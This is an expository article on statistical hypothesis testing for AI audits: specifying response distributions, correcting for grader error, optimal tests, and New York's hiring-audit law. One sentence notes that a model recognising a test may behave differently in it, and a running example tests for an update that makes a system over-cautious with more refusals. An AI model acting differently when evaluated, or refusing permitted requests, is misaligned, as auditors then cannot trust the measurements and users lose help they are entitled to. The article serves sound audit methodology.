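# Testing AI systems against a specified distribution of behaviour: optimal tests and tests learned from simulation

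## What it means to test an AI system against a specified distribution of behaviour

An AI audit checks whether an AI system meets a stated requirement, which may come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own published policy. Auditors can look for evidence in the training data or the code, but the most direct evidence is the system's behaviour. To test behaviour, the auditor sends the system requests, records the responses and compares them with the requirement.

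Most current systems answer partly at random. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then draws one, so it may help with a request once and refuse the same request the next time. A requirement on such a system is often a requirement on probabilities, even if its drafters didn't write it that way. The auditor has a finite batch of responses and must decide whether they could plausibly have come from the probabilities that the requirement allows.

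Statisticians call this hypothesis testing, and for some problems they have known the best possible test since the 1930s. The classical tests need a formula for the probability of the data. If an auditor has no formula but can simulate data, a neural network trained on the simulations can provide a test instead. How close these trained tests come to the best possible ones is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one. The problem must be set up properly before either question has a clear answer.

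### Why one response is not enough

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models, 20 times each, while varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Another language model graded each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one of these grades. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with the majority of the 20 for 92.5% of requests. The models are small (7 to 12 billion parameters) and some of the variation comes from the grader, so the percentages may well not carry over to larger systems.

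Single responses have a more basic problem than instability. Suppose, as an invented example, that a specification requires a system to comply with a certain class of requests with probability 0.70, ask a clarifying question with probability 0.25 and refuse with probability 0.05. The developer fears that an update has made the system over-cautious, changing these probabilities to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. All three responses are allowed in both cases, so no single response can violate the specification. Only the frequencies can be wrong. A refusal is three times as probable after the feared change, so one refusal is weak evidence of the change and many refusals are strong evidence.

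If the auditor draws each request afresh from the class and the responses are independent, the specification gives the probability of every possible result. For $c$ compliances, $q$ questions and $r$ refusals among $n = c + q + r$ responses, it is

$$\frac{n!}{c!\,q!\,r!}\;0.70^{c}\;0.25^{q}\;0.05^{r}.$$

The proviso about fresh requests matters because a system could meet this specification in two ways. It could always comply with 70% of the requests, always query another 25% and always refuse the remaining 5%, or it could choose among these responses at random, with the same probabilities, on every request. Larsen's results for Llama look more like the first pattern, since 68% of the requests got the same label all 20 times. An auditor therefore needs to send many different requests to learn about the class, because sending one request a hundred times only shows how the system responds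 to that request.

### Where the probabilities come from

Few real specifications state the probability of each behaviour. An auditor can derive a distribution from a numerical rule, an approved reference model or a written policy, and the source determines what the auditor can simulate.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives numerical rules a general form, in which the requirement is a function $g$ and a system $f$ complies if and only if $g(f) \le 0$. One of its examples is statistical parity, a fairness rule under which a hiring tool must select members of two groups at rates that differ by at most $\eta$. Here $g$ is the absolute difference between the two rates, minus $\eta$. A cap on a system's failure rate can be written in the same form.

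When the rule fixes every probability, as in the three-answer example, the auditor can simulate a compliant system with a random-number generator and calculate the probability of any result. A limit such as "refuse at most 5% of the time" allows a refusal rate of 0.05, 0.03 or 0, with any split of the rest between compliance and questions, so the auditor has to choose which compliant system to simulate. In both cases the simulation produces only labels, not text, because the rule doesn't specify how a refusal should be worded. Cen and Alur also mention worst-case rules, such as a cap on the most toxic output over a set of inputs. These rules aren't about frequencies, and a random sample of responses gives little evidence of whether a system follows them unless the auditor can try every input in the set.

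Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, start from an approved model. They send it prompts and use a scoring function to give each response a number between 0 and 1 (for toxicity, say). They call the distribution of these scores the behaviour distribution, and it depends on the prompts, the model and the scoring function. In one of their motivating cases, a regulator certifies a language model and afterwards can reach the deployed version only by sending it requests. The distance between the certified and deployed behaviour distributions must be at most $\epsilon$, a tolerance that the regulator picks. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero forbids any change in the distribution.

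With a reference model, the auditor can simulate the specified behaviour in full, including its text, for as long as someone keeps the certified model running. However, the auditor usually has no formula for the probability of a given score, because a great many different texts earn the same one. Another weakness is that any errors in the certified model's behaviour become part of the specification.

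A written policy takes the most work to test against. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, turned it into 596 prompts covering 225 clauses, each with a short rubric. A grader model scores every response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response counts as compliant if the median is 6 or 7. By this measure, GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%.

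Those are observed rates, but a test also needs a permitted rate, and Guo and Wolfe do not name one. They warn against relying on the absolute scores, which are not weighted by importance or by how often each situation comes up in real use. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, which Chan wrote for the research organisation GovAI, includes a target level of adherence, in numbers or in words, among the things that developers could define and describe. It also concedes that a figure such as 95% may not mean much to an outsider. Still, some rate below 100% seems unavoidable. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and said that its current models did not yet fully reflect it, so no statistical test is needed to establish that their adherence is imperfect.

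The measured rate also depends on the choice of scenarios. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write test prompts for each statement in guidelines from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It kept 20 prompts per statement, spread evenly over a judge model's scores, to draw out both compliant and non-compliant responses. With each developer's own model as the judge, Anthropic's model scored about 82% on its developer's guidelines, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. A different selection of prompts would have given different figures for the same models.

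Judges can also interpret the wording of a policy differently. Ahmed and colleagues found judges marking responses as non-compliant because they explained how to perform CPR, when the statement on imminent harm calls for disclaimers and generic advice. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, asked three models from different developers to check responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time. On the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most from one another, a majority vote of the graders failed all five OpenAI models in 9.7% of cases. For the same models and policy, the figure was 49.4% when a single objection was enough to fail a response.

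So an auditor who starts from a written policy has to supply the scenarios, the grader and the permitted rates before simulating anything. Simulating labels is then as easy as it is under a numerical rule, but simulating realistic text is harder. Guo and Wolfe wrote hypothetical compliant and non-compliant responses to check their rubrics. These examples illustrate compliance but don't show how often a compliant system would produce each response.

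### Hypotheses, size and power

The null hypothesis is the claim under test, which for now is that the system meets its specification. The alternative is the departure that the test should detect. A hypothesis is simple if it fixes one distribution and composite if it allows more than one. In the three-answer example, both hypotheses are simple. If the null hypothesis becomes "the system refuses at most 5% of the time", or the alternative becomes "any other probabilities", that hypothesis is composite. Most real specifications lead to composite hypotheses.

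A test reduces the data to one number, the test statistic, and rejects the null hypothesis when that number crosses a threshold. A simple test for the example is to collect 100 responses, count the refusals and reject if there are ten or more. This is not the best test, because it ignores the fall in compliance. A system that meets the specification produces ten or more refusals with probability 0.028. This probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis is called the size of the test. For a composite null hypothesis, the size is the highest such probability over all the distributions in the set.

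Auditors normally set an upper limit on the size in advance, called the level and written $\alpha$. A common choice is 0.05. A threshold of nine refusals would have a size of 0.063, so ten is the lowest threshold that keeps the size at or below 0.05. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects when a given alternative is true. Here, the power against the feared change is 0.94, which is the probability of ten or more refusals if that change has happened.

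The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Eleven refusals in 100 have a p-value of 0.011, and eight have a p-value of 0.13. Rejecting whenever the p-value is at most $\alpha$ gives the same decisions as using the threshold. A p-value of 0.011 does not mean that the system has a 1.1% chance of being compliant. That chance would depend on how plausible compliance was before the test, which the p-value calculation does not use.

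### Unknowns that are not in question

The parameter of interest is the unknown that the audit is about, such as the refusal rate. A nuisance parameter is an unknown that affects the data but is not itself of interest. AI audits have several nuisance parameters, which can seriously distort the results.

The grader's error rate is the clearest example. Suppose the grader in the three-answer example mistakes one in five clarifying questions for refusals. A system that meets the specification exactly then appears to refuse 10% of the time, and the ten-refusal test rejects it with probability 0.55 instead of 0.028.

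Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for errors like these when the requirement is a limit on the failure rate. Let TPR be the share of real failures that the grader flags and FPR the share of good responses that it flags by mistake. A system whose true failure rate is exactly $L$ will show a flagged rate of

$$\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,L.$$

With a limit of 5%, a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, the flagged rate at the limit is 14%, so the auditor should compare the grader's count with 14%. Feng and colleagues estimate the two rates from a small set of human-labelled responses and make the threshold stricter to allow for error in those estimates. This reduces the test's power, and in their comparison no practical method did as well as a test that used the exact rates.

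An auditor also cannot safely reuse error rates from an earlier audit, because they can differ between models. Larsen looked at requests for which a model had produced exactly the same text five times. The grader gave differing grades to the identical texts on 1 of 643 such requests for Llama 3.1 8B, but on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The mix of prompts has a similar effect. Suppose 80% of the requests in the class are routine and the system refuses 2% of them, while the other 20% are borderline and it refuses 17% of them. Overall it refuses 5% of the time, as it should. An auditor whose sample happens to be half borderline will see a refusal rate of 9.5%, even though the system hasn't changed. One remedy is to keep the mix constant. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking a fixed set of de-identified conversations from real use and having different models continue each one from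 the same point. A model that recognises a test may still behave differently in it.

Sampling settings also affect a system's behaviour. In Larsen's data for Llama, the share of requests with inconsistent labels across five seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Being able to set the temperature removes one unknown, but an auditor who cannot set it, or does not know which temperature users get, has to allow for a range of values.

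### An audit as a hypothesis test: New York's hiring law

Cen and Alur describe an audit as a hypothesis test with four components. The evidence is what the auditor has collected, such as 100 labelled responses. The decision rule maps the evidence to a verdict, such as "non-compliant if there are ten or more refusals". The tolerance, or level $\alpha$, is the highest false-alarm rate the auditor will accept. The statistical model is the set of assumptions about how the system produced the evidence, for example that the requests came independently from a known mix. People most easily leave out the model, but without it neither the size nor the power of the test has a definite value.

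They try the scheme on New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023. Under this law, employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year. The city's rules list the figures to calculate, including selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. Auditors normally calculate them from historical data on the tool's use. If an employer has too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, it may rely on "test data" instead, as Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules* explains. *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* defines test data as data for a bias audit that is not historical. Applicants whose sex or race nobody recorded are left out of the calculation, because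 the rules bar auditors from inferring it.

Cen and Alur think the auditor mainly needs the distribution of applicants. The law concerns outcomes and the figures are rates, so sending the tool inputs and observing its outputs should be enough access to the model. They see a problem with the phrase "statistically significant", because significance means rejecting a null hypothesis and the law does not specify one. If the null hypothesis is that the tool is unbiased, and this is true, more data will produce a significant result only through a false alarm. An instruction to gather data until the audit is significant therefore has no proper stopping point.

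A failure to reject does not confirm compliance either. In the three-answer example with only 20 responses, keeping the size under 0.05 means the auditor can reject only if there are at least four refusals. A system that has drifted to a refusal rate of 0.15 produces fewer than four with probability 0.65, so the test will probably find no significant departure whether or not the system has drifted. Such a finding is worth little unless the report also gives the test's power.

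It is unclear how much the drafting has mattered in practice. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" and cited problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews.

### Who has to prove what

The discussion so far has presumed compliance, so the system passes unless the evidence is strong enough to reject that presumption. An auditor can also swap the hypotheses, presuming a violation and passing the system only if the evidence is strong enough to reject that presumption. Cen and Alur liken the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, where the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn it.

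Swapping the presumption changes the provider's incentive to share data. Under a presumption of compliance, the provider has no reason to hand over data, because the auditor can rarely reject that presumption on thin evidence. Cen and Alur argue that Local Law 144, read this way, gives employers an incentive to release as little historical data as they can. Under a presumption of violation, the provider needs the auditor to reject the presumption, so it has a strong reason to help the auditor get enough data to do so.

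The three-answer example shows the size of the effect. In the table, the auditor counts refusals and tests at the 0.05 level. The presumption of violation is that the refusal rate is 0.15 or more.

| | 20 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Presuming compliance:** fail the system at | 4 or more refusals | 10 or more refusals |
| Chance of failing a system that refuses at 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.028 |
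| Chance of failing a system that refuses at 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| **Presuming violation:** pass the system at | 0 refusals | 8 or fewer refusals |
| Chance of passing a system that refuses at 0.15 | 0.039 | 0.027 |
| Chance of passing a system that refuses at 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.94 |

With 20 responses, a bad system usually passes if the auditor presumes compliance, and a good one usually fails if the auditor presumes violation. With 100, the two procedures nearly agree. Nine refusals, however, are too few to show a violation but too many to show compliance, so whether the system passes depends on which presumption the auditor chose before seeing any data.

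Feng and colleagues presume violation, so their null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate is at or above the limit. Rejecting it certifies the model, and the significance level therefore caps the chance of certifying an unsafe one. That seems the natural choice before a release, when the worse mistake is to approve a dangerous system. For routine monitoring of a system that has already passed, a presumption of compliance is easier to defend, because every false alarm leads to an investigation. Cen and Alur let the choice depend on the context.

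Presuming violation instead of compliance also has a technical drawback. An auditor can presume that a system's probabilities are exactly 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, but no amount of data can prove it, since a refusal rate of 0.0501 would look the same as 0.05. An auditor who presumes violation therefore has to state a margin, which is how far a system may stray from the specified probabilities and still count as compliant. In Feng and colleagues' set-up, the limit on the failure rate serves as this margin. Richter and colleagues' $\epsilon$ could also serve as one, although they use it with a presumption of compliance.

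## The best possible tests when the probabilities are known

An auditor with 50 responses from the three-answer system could count refusals, count compliances or compute a more elaborate statistic. Any of these gives a valid test if the threshold keeps the size at or below the level. The tests differ in power, and when both hypotheses are simple, we can construct the most powerful of all valid tests.

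### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

The method comes from Neyman and Pearson's 1933 paper, *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They wanted a rule of behaviour that would rarely be wrong in the long run, because they did not think a probability calculation could settle whether a particular hypothesis was true. Such a rule marks out a region of the possible data sets and rejects the null hypothesis whenever the data fall inside it. Among regions of the same size, Neyman and Pearson looked for the one that the data would fall in most often if the alternative were true.

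Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability of the data set $x$ under the null hypothesis and $p_1(x)$ its probability under the alternative. Let $R$ be the region of all data sets whose likelihood ratio, $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$, is at least a constant $k$, and let $\alpha$ be the size of $R$. According to the lemma, no region of size $\alpha$ or less has more power than $R$.

Including a data set $x$ in the region adds $p_0(x)$ to the false-alarm probability and $p_1(x)$ to the power. The auditor should therefore add data sets in decreasing order of the ratio $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$ until the false-alarm probability reaches the permitted limit.

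The proof takes a few lines. Let $S$ be any rival region whose size is at most $\alpha$. Set aside the data sets that $R$ and $S$ have in common, and call the rest of $R$ $A$ and the rest of $S$ $B$. Every data set in $A$ has $p_1(x) \ge k\,p_0(x)$. Every data set in $B$ lies outside $R$, so it has $p_1(x) < k\,p_0(x)$. Writing $P_0$ and $P_1$ for the total probability of a region under each hypothesis, we also have $P_0(B) \le P_0(A)$, because the size of $S$ does not exceed that of $R$. Therefore

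$$P_1(A) \;\ge\; k\,P_0(A) \;\ge\; k\,P_0(B) \;\ge\; P_1(B).$$

Putting the common data sets back adds the same amount to both ends, so $R$ has at least as much power as $S$.

Any increasing function of the likelihood ratio leads to the same test, and the logarithm is usually the easiest to work with. When the data are counts, only certain sizes are possible, so an auditor who wants exactly 0.05 would have to toss a biased coin to decide whether to reject when the data fall on the edge of the rejection region. Most people accept a slightly smaller size instead.

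Even in a textbook problem, using the wrong statistic can make a test miss more real differences. Neyman and Pearson considered five observations from a normal distribution with a known mean and tested, at the 1% level, whether its standard deviation was larger than specified. The best test uses the average squared distance from the known mean, while the familiar sample variance uses squared distances from the sample's own mean. When the true standard deviation was twice the specified one, the best test missed the difference with probability 0.42 and the test based on the sample variance missed it with probability 0.49. When it was three times as large, the probabilities were 0.11 and 0.17.

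### The best test for the three answers

When responses are independent, the likelihood ratio of a batch is the product of the ratios of its responses, so its logarithm is a sum. In the three-answer example, each compliance, question or refusal adds the logarithm of its probability after the feared change divided by its specified probability:

$$\ln\frac{0.60}{0.70} \approx -0.154, \qquad \ln\frac{0.25}{0.25} = 0, \qquad \ln\frac{0.15}{0.05} \approx 1.099.$$

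A question adds zero to the total because it is equally likely under both hypotheses. About seven compliances cancel one refusal. A batch with 30 compliances, 13 questions and 7 refusals has a total of about 3.07, so it is about 21 times as probable after the feared change as before it.

The threshold and the power depend on the distribution of the total. With 50 responses, the total has a mean of $-2.65$ and a standard deviation of 1.93 if the system meets the specification, and a mean of 3.62 and a standard deviation of 3.08 if the feared change has happened. If we approximate the total as normally distributed, the 5% threshold is 0.52 and the power is 0.84. Under the same approximation, a test that counts only compliances has a power of 0.46.

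The approximation slightly understates the test's size. Refusals are rare under the specification, which skews the distribution of the total, so a threshold of 0.52 has a true size of about 0.065. Summing the exact probabilities gives the following results.

| Test on 50 responses | Rejects when | Size | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | total log ratio is at least 0.72 | 0.050 | 0.82 |
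| Refusals only | there are 6 or more refusals | 0.038 | 0.78 |
| Compliances only | there are 29 or fewer compliances | 0.048 | 0.44 |

Counting refusals is nearly as good as the best test here, and part of the remaining gap in power comes from the counting test's smaller size. A sensible statistic chosen by hand can therefore do well. The lemma is still useful in practice because it gives the maximum power possible at a given size, so the auditor can tell how much power a convenient test loses.

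### When no test is best against everything

Suppose the developer also worries that the update has made the system ask too many questions, with probabilities of 0.55 for a compliance, 0.40 for a question and 0.05 for a refusal. The log ratios for this change are about $-0.241$, 0.470 and 0, in the same order. The best test against the first change ignores questions, and the best test against the second ignores refusals. With 50 responses and the normal approximation, each test is poor at detecting the other change.

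| Best test against | Power if refusals have risen | Power if questions have risen |
|---|---|---|
| More refusals | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| More questions | 0.13 | 0.77 |

If the alternative includes both changes, no test can have the highest power against each of them. A test with the highest power for its size against every distribution in the alternative is called uniformly most powerful. Cen and Alur call it an ideal benchmark for audits but note that it does not always exist. They suggest that New York's call for a "statistically significant" bias audit could mean running the uniformly most powerful test at a tolerance fixed in advance. But no such test exists for an audit that compares the selection rates of men and women and counts bias in either direction. The best tests for bias against women and for bias against men put their whole rejection regions on opposite sides.

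A uniformly most powerful test does exist for many questions that involve one parameter and one direction. Take the null hypothesis "the system refuses at most 5% of the time" and the alternative that it refuses more often. For any two refusal rates $\rho_0 < \rho_1$, the likelihood ratio of $r$ refusals among $n$ responses is

$$\left(\frac{\rho_1}{\rho_0}\right)^{r}\left(\frac{1-\rho_1}{1-\rho_0}\right)^{n-r},$$

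which increases with $r$. Rejecting for a high likelihood ratio is therefore the same as rejecting for many refusals, whatever the value of $\rho_1$. Statisticians call this property a monotone likelihood ratio. The probability of a false alarm is highest when the refusal rate is exactly 5%, so the auditor can set the threshold there and be safe for every lower rate.

The rule doesn't fix how the remaining responses divide between compliances and questions, so this division is a nuisance parameter. It doesn't affect the distribution of the number of refusals. For any alternative, the auditor can pick a system that follows the rule, refuses 5% of the time, and divides its other responses in the same proportions as the alternative does. The best test between these two distributions uses only the refusal count. So the test from the previous section, which rejects at ten refusals in 100, is the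 most powerful of its size for this null hypothesis, even though it is not the best test of the exact probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

Neyman and Pearson found the same distinction between one-sided and two-sided alternatives for the mean of a normal distribution with known spread. If the alternatives are all higher means, one test is best against all of them. If the mean could be either higher or lower, each side has a different best test, and an auditor has to compromise between them.

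### Keeping the size constant

Most nuisance parameters are harder to handle than the division between compliances and questions. The grader's false-alarm rate, for example, changes the distribution of the flags themselves, so the right threshold depends on that rate. One response is to consider only tests whose size is the same for every value of the nuisance parameter, and to look for the most powerful of these.

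Neyman and Pearson introduced this restriction for composite null hypotheses. Their leading case was "Student's" 1908 test for the mean of a normal distribution whose standard deviation is unknown. Student's statistic divides the distance between the sample mean and the specified mean by an estimate of its standard error. If the true standard deviation doubles, the numerator and denominator both tend to double, and the distribution of their ratio doesn't change. A statistic with this property is called pivotal, so one threshold works for every value of the nuisance parameter.

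Wald (1943), in *Tests of Statistical Hypotheses Concerning Several Parameters When the Number of Observations is Large*, objected to always requiring constant size, because tests with exactly constant size do not always exist. Even where they do, requiring one may rule out a test whose size varies a little but whose power is much better. Wald required only that the size never exceed $\alpha$ for any value of the nuisance parameter. An auditor has little reason to ask for more, since a false-alarm rate below the limit does no harm in itself. Constant size is attractive because it often makes a threshold easy to find.

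### Choosing where the power goes

If no test is best against every alternative, an auditor can ask for the highest average power instead. The average needs weights, which state how much the power against each alternative matters. Once the weights are fixed, the problem has an exact solution. The average of the powers against several alternatives equals the power against a single mixed distribution, in which one of the alternatives is drawn at random according to the weights and then produces the data. The mixture is a simple hypothesis, so the Neyman-Pearson lemma applies to it. For a simple null hypothesis, the test with the best average power rejects when

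$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

is large, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th alternative and $w_i$ its weight.

Suppose a specification requires a refusal rate of exactly 5% and the auditor collects 1,900 responses. Under the specification, the expected number of refusals is 95, with a standard deviation of 9.5. A true rate of 6% would raise the expected number by two standard deviations, and a rate of 4% would lower it by two. Let $z$ be the number of refusals minus 95, divided by 9.5, and treat it as normal with the same spread at all three rates. At the 5% significance level, the best tests for three sets of weights are as follows.

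| Weight on 6% and on 4% | Rejects when $z$ is | Power at 6% | Power at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | above 1.64 | 0.64 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | above 1.67 or below −2.77 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | above 1.96 or below −1.96 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Moving a tenth of the weight to the lower rate reduces power by about 0.01 at 6% and increases it by 0.22 at 4%. An auditor with any interest in detecting a fall in the rate should probably make that change.

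The weights determine which alternatives the test has the most power to detect, and they don't have to reflect how likely those alternatives are. A poor choice reduces power against the alternatives that matter but doesn't change the false-alarm rate. The auditor must still choose the weights before seeing the data, because fitting them to the data would raise that rate.

Carzon, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *On Focusing Statistical Power for Searches and Measurements in Particle Physics*, compared weighted tests with the usual physics statistic on two simulated problems. The usual statistic has the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter value in its denominator instead of a weighted average. They measured the length of the confidence interval, which is the set of parameter values that the test does not reject, so a shorter interval means more power. For the strength of a Higgs boson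 signal, the median length of the 68% interval fell from 1.08 with the usual statistic to 0.94 with broad weights and 0.85 with narrow ones. In a dark-matter search with no true signal, it fell from 7.86 to 4.17 and 2.73.

These gains depend mostly on using a lenient confidence level. For 95% intervals in the dark-matter search, the lengths were 12.10, 10.66 and 10.74, and the narrow weights no longer had an advantage over the broad ones. Carzon and colleagues note that narrow weights lose power when the true value is far from their centre. With a true signal strength of 10, the median lower limit at the 68% level was 2.20 for the broad weights and 1.28 for the narrow ones. Both were better than the usual statistic, whose median lower limit was zero.

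Wald had looked for weights that would need no such judgement. He gave equal weight to alternatives that are equally far from the null hypothesis, measuring distance by how precisely the data determine each parameter. With one parameter of interest, there are just two alternatives at any given distance, one on each side. If $z$ is normal with standard deviation 1 and the alternatives have means $c$ and $-c$, the weighted likelihood ratio is

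$$\tfrac12\left(e^{cz - c^2/2} + e^{-cz - c^2/2}\right) = e^{-c^2/2}\cosh(cz).$$

For any value of $c$, $\cosh(cz)$ rises as $z$ moves away from zero in either direction, so the two-sided test in the last row of the table is the best on average at every distance, not only at two standard deviations.

With several parameters of interest, the alternatives at a given distance form an ellipse or its equivalent in more dimensions. Wald stretched this shape into a sphere, spread the weight evenly over the sphere and showed by a similar symmetry argument that one test has the best average power at every distance. The same test is also what he called most stringent. A test's shortfall at an alternative is the difference between its power and the highest power any test of the same size could reach there, and the most stringent test has the smallest maximum shortfall.

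These results hold exactly for normally distributed data with known variances and correlations. Wald proved that they hold approximately for other data when there are many observations, because the best-fitting parameter values are then close to normally distributed. His test measures the distance between those values and the values specified by the null hypothesis.

### The profile likelihood ratio

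In practice, many researchers use a related statistic that compares how well the two hypotheses can be made to fit. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of interest, $\nu$ for the nuisance parameters and $L(\theta,\nu)$ for the probability of the observed data when the parameters have those values. To test $\theta = \theta_0$, the profile likelihood ratio is

$$\lambda(\theta_0) = \frac{L(\theta_0,\,\hat\nu(\theta_0))}{L(\hat\theta,\,\hat\nu)},$$

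in the notation of Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026), in *VERaiPHY*, a statistical reference for physicists. In the numerator, $\hat\nu(\theta_0)$ is the value of the nuisance parameters that fits best when $\theta$ is held at $\theta_0$. In the denominator, every parameter takes its best-fitting value. The ratio cannot exceed 1, and a low value counts against the null hypothesis. The usual test statistic is $t = -2\ln\lambda(\theta_0)$, which is zero when the null hypothesis fits as well as anything else and grows as the fit gets worse.

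Wilks's theorem gives the threshold. If the null hypothesis is true and the sample is large, $t$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, where $k$ is the number of parameters that the null hypothesis fixes. This is the distribution of the sum of the squares of $k$ independent standard normal variables. For one parameter, $t$ exceeds 3.84 with probability 0.05. In large samples, the distribution of $t$ under the null hypothesis does not depend on the value of $\nu$, so the statistic is pivotal and the auditor needs only one threshold.

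The theorem requires the null hypothesis to be a special case of the larger model, and the larger model to include the true distribution. The number of parameters must stay fixed as the sample grows. Different parameter values must give different distributions, the likelihood must be a smooth function of the parameters, and the true values must not lie on the edge of the permitted range. Wald's large-sample results rest on similar assumptions. For example, he required that the best-fitting values converge on the true ones uniformly across all parameter values, and that the information in the data about any combination of parameters never get close to zero.

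Neyman and Pearson had proposed this kind of statistic in 1928 on intuitive grounds. In 1933 they showed that it reproduces the best test of a simple null hypothesis when one test is best against all alternatives. Otherwise they called its rejection region a compromise, "good" but not best. Wald's work gave the compromise a firmer basis. Heinrich (2022) explains in *Learning Optimal Test Statistics in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* that the profile likelihood ratio has the best average power in large samples under Wald's weighting, because the log-likelihood is then nearly quadratic around its peak and $t$ almost equals Wald's squared distance. Heinrich uses this fact to train neural networks towards the same statistic when no formula is available.

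The test is therefore optimal only on average over alternatives on all sides of the null hypothesis, weighted in one particular way. An auditor who cares only about a rise in violations can do better with a one-sided version, and one who cares about particular changes can do better with weights that favour those changes.

### An audit with an imperfect grader

An invented audit shows how a nuisance parameter can weaken a test. A grader model checks 1,000 transcripts from the system and flags 38 of them as violations. It also checks 1,000 transcripts that people have carefully read and found clean, and flags 20 of those, all false alarms. The null hypothesis is that the audited transcripts contain no violations.

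Let $\nu$ be the expected number of false alarms in 1,000 transcripts and $\mu$ the expected number of extra flags due to real violations. The parameter of interest is $\mu$, and $\nu$ is the nuisance parameter. Flags are rare, so each count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, in which a count $x$ with mean $m$ has probability $e^{-m}m^x/x!$. The audited count has mean $\mu + \nu$ and the clean count has mean $\nu$, assuming that the grader is equally prone to false alarms on both sets. Physicists have an equivalent, the on-off problem, in which they count events once with a possible signal present and once with background only.

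If $\mu$ is free, the best fit matches both counts exactly, with $\hat\nu = 20$ and $\hat\mu = 18$. If $\mu = 0$, both counts have the same mean, and the best value is their average, 29. Most terms cancel in the ratio, leaving

$$t = 2\left[38\ln\frac{38}{29} + 20\ln\frac{20}{29}\right] \approx 5.68.$$

The square root of $t$ is 2.38. Violations can only add flags, so the auditor needs the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.38, which is 0.009.

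This problem also has an exact test whose size is constant, except that counts are discrete and so allow only certain sizes. If there are no violations, each of the 58 flags is equally likely to fall in either set, whatever the false-alarm rate. The number in the audited set is then distributed like the number of heads in 58 tosses of a fair coin, and the probability of 38 or more is 0.012. At the 1% level, the profile likelihood ratio test rejects the null hypothesis but the exact test does not.

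Now suppose the auditor treats the false-alarm rate as known to be 2%, because 20 of the 1,000 clean transcripts were flagged. The audited count then has a mean of 20 under the null hypothesis, and the probability of 38 or more flags is 0.0002. This p-value is more than fifty times smaller than the exact one, only because the auditor has ignored the uncertainty in the count of 20 false alarms. Another clean set of the same size could easily have produced 15 or 25.

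Checking the grader on more human-labelled clean transcripts reduces this loss of power, which Feng and colleagues also found. If the grader had flagged 200 out of 10,000, the estimated rate would still be 2%, but the p-value from the profile likelihood ratio would fall to about 0.0004.

### Where the large-sample results fail

Small counts are the most obvious difficulty. Suppose the grader flags four audited transcripts and no clean ones. The statistic is $t = 8\ln 2 \approx 5.55$, nearly the same as before, and the normal approximation again gives a p-value of 0.009. But the coin-toss test gives 0.0625, the probability that four tosses of a fair coin all come up heads. Part of this difference arises because the coin-toss test is cautious with so few flags. Still, if the expected number of false alarms is about 2.5 in each set, a value of $t$ this large with more flags in the audited set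 occurs with probability 0.021, over twice the 0.009 from the normal approximation. An auditor who can simulate the null hypothesis can set the threshold from the simulated values instead of relying on Wilks's theorem.

A parameter at the edge of its range causes a different error. The number of violations can't be negative, so the null hypothesis $\mu = 0$ is at the boundary of the permitted range. When the audited set has fewer flags than the clean set, the best permitted value of $\mu$ is zero, and so is $t$. With large counts this happens about half the time under the null hypothesis, whereas a chi-squared variable is practically never exactly zero. An auditor who used the chi-squared threshold of 3.84 would have a test of size 0.025 instead of 0.05 and would lose power. Using the one-sided normal probability, as in the grader example, corrects this. Carzon and colleagues handled the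 boundary in their physics problems by letting the fitted signal strength go slightly outside its permitted range.

The most serious failure occurs when the number of nuisance parameters grows with the data. Suppose a specification requires the scores of a system's answers to the same request to have a variance of 1. An auditor sends each of 100 requests twice. Some requests tend to earn higher scores than others, so each has its own unknown mean, and there are 100 nuisance parameters for 200 observations. Let the scores be normally distributed around these means.

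The profile likelihood sets each unknown mean to the average of its two scores. That average lies closer to the two scores than the true mean typically does, so the fitted variance comes out at about half the true one. If the system meets the specification exactly, the best-fitting variance is about 0.5 and the statistic is about

$$t \approx 200\left(\ln 2 - \tfrac12\right) \approx 38.6,$$

against a threshold of 3.84. The test rejects a compliant system more than 99.9% of the time. Sending more requests makes matters worse, because each one brings another unknown mean and the fitted variance stays near 0.5 while the test becomes more certain of it.

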